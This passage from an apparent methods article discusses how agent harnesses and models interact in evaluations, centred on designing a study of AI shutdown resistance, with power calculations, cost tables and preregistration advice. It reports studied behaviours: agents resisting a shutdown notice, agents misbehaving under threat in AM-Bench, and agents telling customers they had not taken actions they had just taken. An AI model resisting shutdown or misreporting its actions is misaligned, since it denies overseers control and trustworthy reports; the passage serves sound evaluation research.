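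In a more controlled experiment, *The Harness Is the Model* (Huyut, 2026) tested four open models as assistants in a simulated bank. Three of the five harnesses each differed from a standard tool loop by one component. One replaced the bank's manual with a search tool, another added a long customer history, and the third had a second copy of the model review each action and message.

When Huyut averaged over the models, the share of cases handled correctly ranged only from 87.3% to 92.1% across harnesses. For a Qwen model, the share ranged from 82.1% with the search tool to 93.6% with the reviewer, enough to move it from last place to first. The harness made no detectable difference to DeepSeek V4.1 Flash's results.

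The evidence for an interaction was nevertheless inconclusive (*p* = 0.07). There were 156 cases per cell. If the runs were independent, a comparison of two models in two harnesses at rates near 90% would have an 80% chance of detecting an interaction only if it was about 13 percentage points or larger. Using the same cases in every cell makes somewhat smaller interactions detectable.

Huyut scored the actions the software executed. This mattered because in about 26% of the episodes with a violation, the agent told the customer it had not taken an action that it had just taken. An open-ended judge reading only the conversation would have recorded these episodes as correct refusals.

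Other studies suggest that the model usually matters more than the harness, at least for success at ordinary tasks. In *Harbor Adapters and Harbor-Index* (2026), the range of model effects was 5.2 times the range of harness effects. *ShellBench* (2026) compared 18 models in five harnesses and found a median range of 47.9 points between models in the same harness and 8.3 points between harnesses for the same model.

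Among the five highest-scoring models, however, those ranges were 7.9 and 9.6 points. Choosing only top scorers narrows the gap between models, but comparisons between developers usually involve such models. *V³AST-Bench* (2026), a safety test for coding agents, also found that the choice of harness affected stronger models more than weaker ones.

### Taking the harness apart

If the four cells show an interaction, the next step is to change one part of the harness at a time. The table lists ablations that would suit the maths quiz.

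| Format | What changes | What the ablation measures |
|---|---|---|
| Text | Whether the model must write its reasoning before each command | The effect of required reasoning |
| Text | Whether a label marks the notice as tool output | The effect of the notice's apparent source |
| Native | Whether the harness returns the model's earlier reasoning, if the API allows a choice | The effect of lost reasoning |
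| Native | Whether the model can make several calls in one reply | How often it misses the warning |
| Both | Whether the model has an explicit way to accept shutdown | How often silence means acceptance |
| Both | Whether the notice announces a shutdown or something harmless | How often the model explores, stops or makes errors for unrelated reasons |

In Gringras's experiment, map-reduce usually removed the multiple-choice options before the model answered the separate parts of a question. When Gringras restored them on 200 questions, Claude recovered 91% of what it had lost under map-reduce and GPT-5.2 recovered 40%, but Llama recovered nothing. So the effect of repairing even a single component differed between model families.

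The other example kept the number of calls fixed and varied their instructions. A chain of four calls with mild instructions changed accuracy on BBQ by less than 4 points in every model. The same chain with strict instructions to look for bias lowered accuracy by 2.3 points for Claude and 22.0 for Mistral, so the wording mattered much more than the extra calls. A shutdown study needs a similar control, since a harness that adds a reviewer also adds the reviewer's prompt.

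Prompt ablations can test the scenario too. *AM-Bench* (2026), a test of harmful behaviour by agents, removed the threat to the agent and the agent's opportunity to act on it, and found almost no misbehaviour when both were absent. Gemini 3.1 Pro misbehaved in an average of 62.1% of runs across the main conditions. Claude Sonnet 4.6 had rates near zero throughout, so removing the threat can't reveal much about a model like it.

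Software faults can look like interactions between harness and model. *Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (Starace, 2026) tested five models in three harnesses, all built in Inspect, on general assistant tasks. A fault interrupted many runs, almost all of them with Anthropic's models. On the harder tasks, the gap between Claude Opus 4.7's best and worst harness was 14 points if interrupted runs counted as failures and 28 points if they were excluded. Half of the 30 combinations of model, harness and difficulty were incomplete. Testers should therefore compare the number of interrupted runs in each combination before interpreting an interaction.

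### How many runs the design needs

For a simple comparison of two rates, the number of runs per condition is approximately

*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

The 1.96 corresponds to a 5% significance level and the 0.84 to 80% power, which means an 80% chance of detecting the difference if it exists. To detect a fall from 20% to 15%, the tester needs about 900 runs per condition, or 1,800 in total.

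An interaction combines the random error of four rates instead of two. Detecting a five-point interaction at similar rates takes about 1,800 runs in each of four cells, or 7,200 in total. Gringras's power calculation assumed 500 cases per group, which is enough to detect a fall from 90% to about 84% in a simple comparison, but not an interaction of that size.

The invented table has a larger interaction, of ten points, which about 430 runs per cell would detect. To establish that the ranking reverses, the tester also has to show that A is less resistant than B in the text format. The gap there is only three points, so this takes about 2,400 runs per family.

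Effects are harder to detect when rates are low. Detecting a fall from 1% to 0.75%, the same relative reduction as from 20% to 15%, takes about 22,000 runs per condition. Detecting an interaction of that size would take around 174,000 runs in total. Some of the rates that Biyani and colleagues found were about this low.

One solution is to use a prompt that produces more resistance, such as Palisade's original wording, though the results may not apply to clearer prompts. Huyut had the opposite problem in a pilot, where every harness handled at least 97% of cases correctly. The main experiment used harder cases, which left more room for differences to appear.

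The cost estimates in the table use an assumed figure of ten cents per run. That is a plausible guess for a short quiz, given Moon's averages of 2.3 to 21.6 cents for one competition maths problem, but a long coding task could cost many times more.

| Design | Cells | Runs per cell | Total runs | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One family, two formats | 2 | 900 | 1,800 | $180 |
| Two families, two formats | 4 | 1,800 | 7,200 | $720 |
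| Three families, two formats | 6 | 1,800 | 10,800 | $1,080 |
| Three families, two formats, three effort levels | 18 | 1,800 | 32,400 | $3,240 |
| The same with two temperatures | 36 | 1,800 | 64,800 | $6,480 |

Model calls cost a modest amount for a research group, at least for the smaller designs, but reading unclear replies and fixing faults may well cost more. A cheaper plan would run the six cells for three families first, then add two effort levels with native calls only. At 900 runs for each extra cell, the plan totals 16,200 runs and costs about $1,620. It can't show whether effort matters more in one format than in the other.

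Testers can also save money by starting each run from a point just before the notice in a recorded session, much as Biyani and colleagues do. But one model's recording contains that model's habits, which may be less natural for models from another family to continue.

### Tuning each interface fairly

A native interface requires many choices, such as how to word the tool descriptions and error messages. A tester who tries 20 versions for one model family and two for another can unintentionally create a difference between them. *There Is No Neutral Harness* (2026) shows how much such choices can matter even in question answering. Across 26 test configurations, one model ranked first in 16, another in eight, and two others in one each.

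Unequal effort is common. Starace notes that METR, in its original work on task length, spent two to three engineer-weeks tuning harnesses for two models and less on the others. Gringras built the test software mainly with Claude Opus 4.6, one of the models under test, and acknowledges that this could have given that model subtle advantages. The main results held without Claude, but that check doesn't show whether the software suited Claude better than the other models.

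A fixed tuning budget would limit the problem. Each family could get two days of work and 200 trial runs on the maths quiz, for example, with no shutdown notice. The tester would aim for commands that parse reliably and problems that the model can finish, then freeze the interface before the first shutdown run so that nobody could choose the version that produced the most or least resistance. Equal budgets may still leave one family with more errors, so the report should include each family's remaining parser failure rate.

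Preregistration, which means publishing the plan before collecting the data, keeps the results from influencing later choices. The plan should specify the scoring rule, treatment of undetermined responses, main comparison, number of runs and conditions for rerunning a cell. It should also set the largest difference that would count as negligible. Gringras set this margin at two points in advance, and could therefore conclude that the average effects of ReAct and multi-agent were negligible, even though both were statistically significant.

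Researchers still change preregistered plans. Gringras replaced the main statistical model, added a sixth AI model, and added the sycophancy questions after realising that the original questions did not test sycophancy. Starace had planned to turn reasoning on but left it off because the costs were unpredictable. Preregistration lets readers see such changes and judge whether they favoured a particular result.

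A common format can also handicap a family, as text-parsed calls did with Claude 4 Sonnet in *MCPVerse*. Dropping the common format would hide this problem, because each family would run in a different interface. Reporting both results is better, along with each family's success on the quiz without a shutdown notice. If a family can barely finish the quiz in the common format, its shutdown result there is weak evidence about its willingness to stop.
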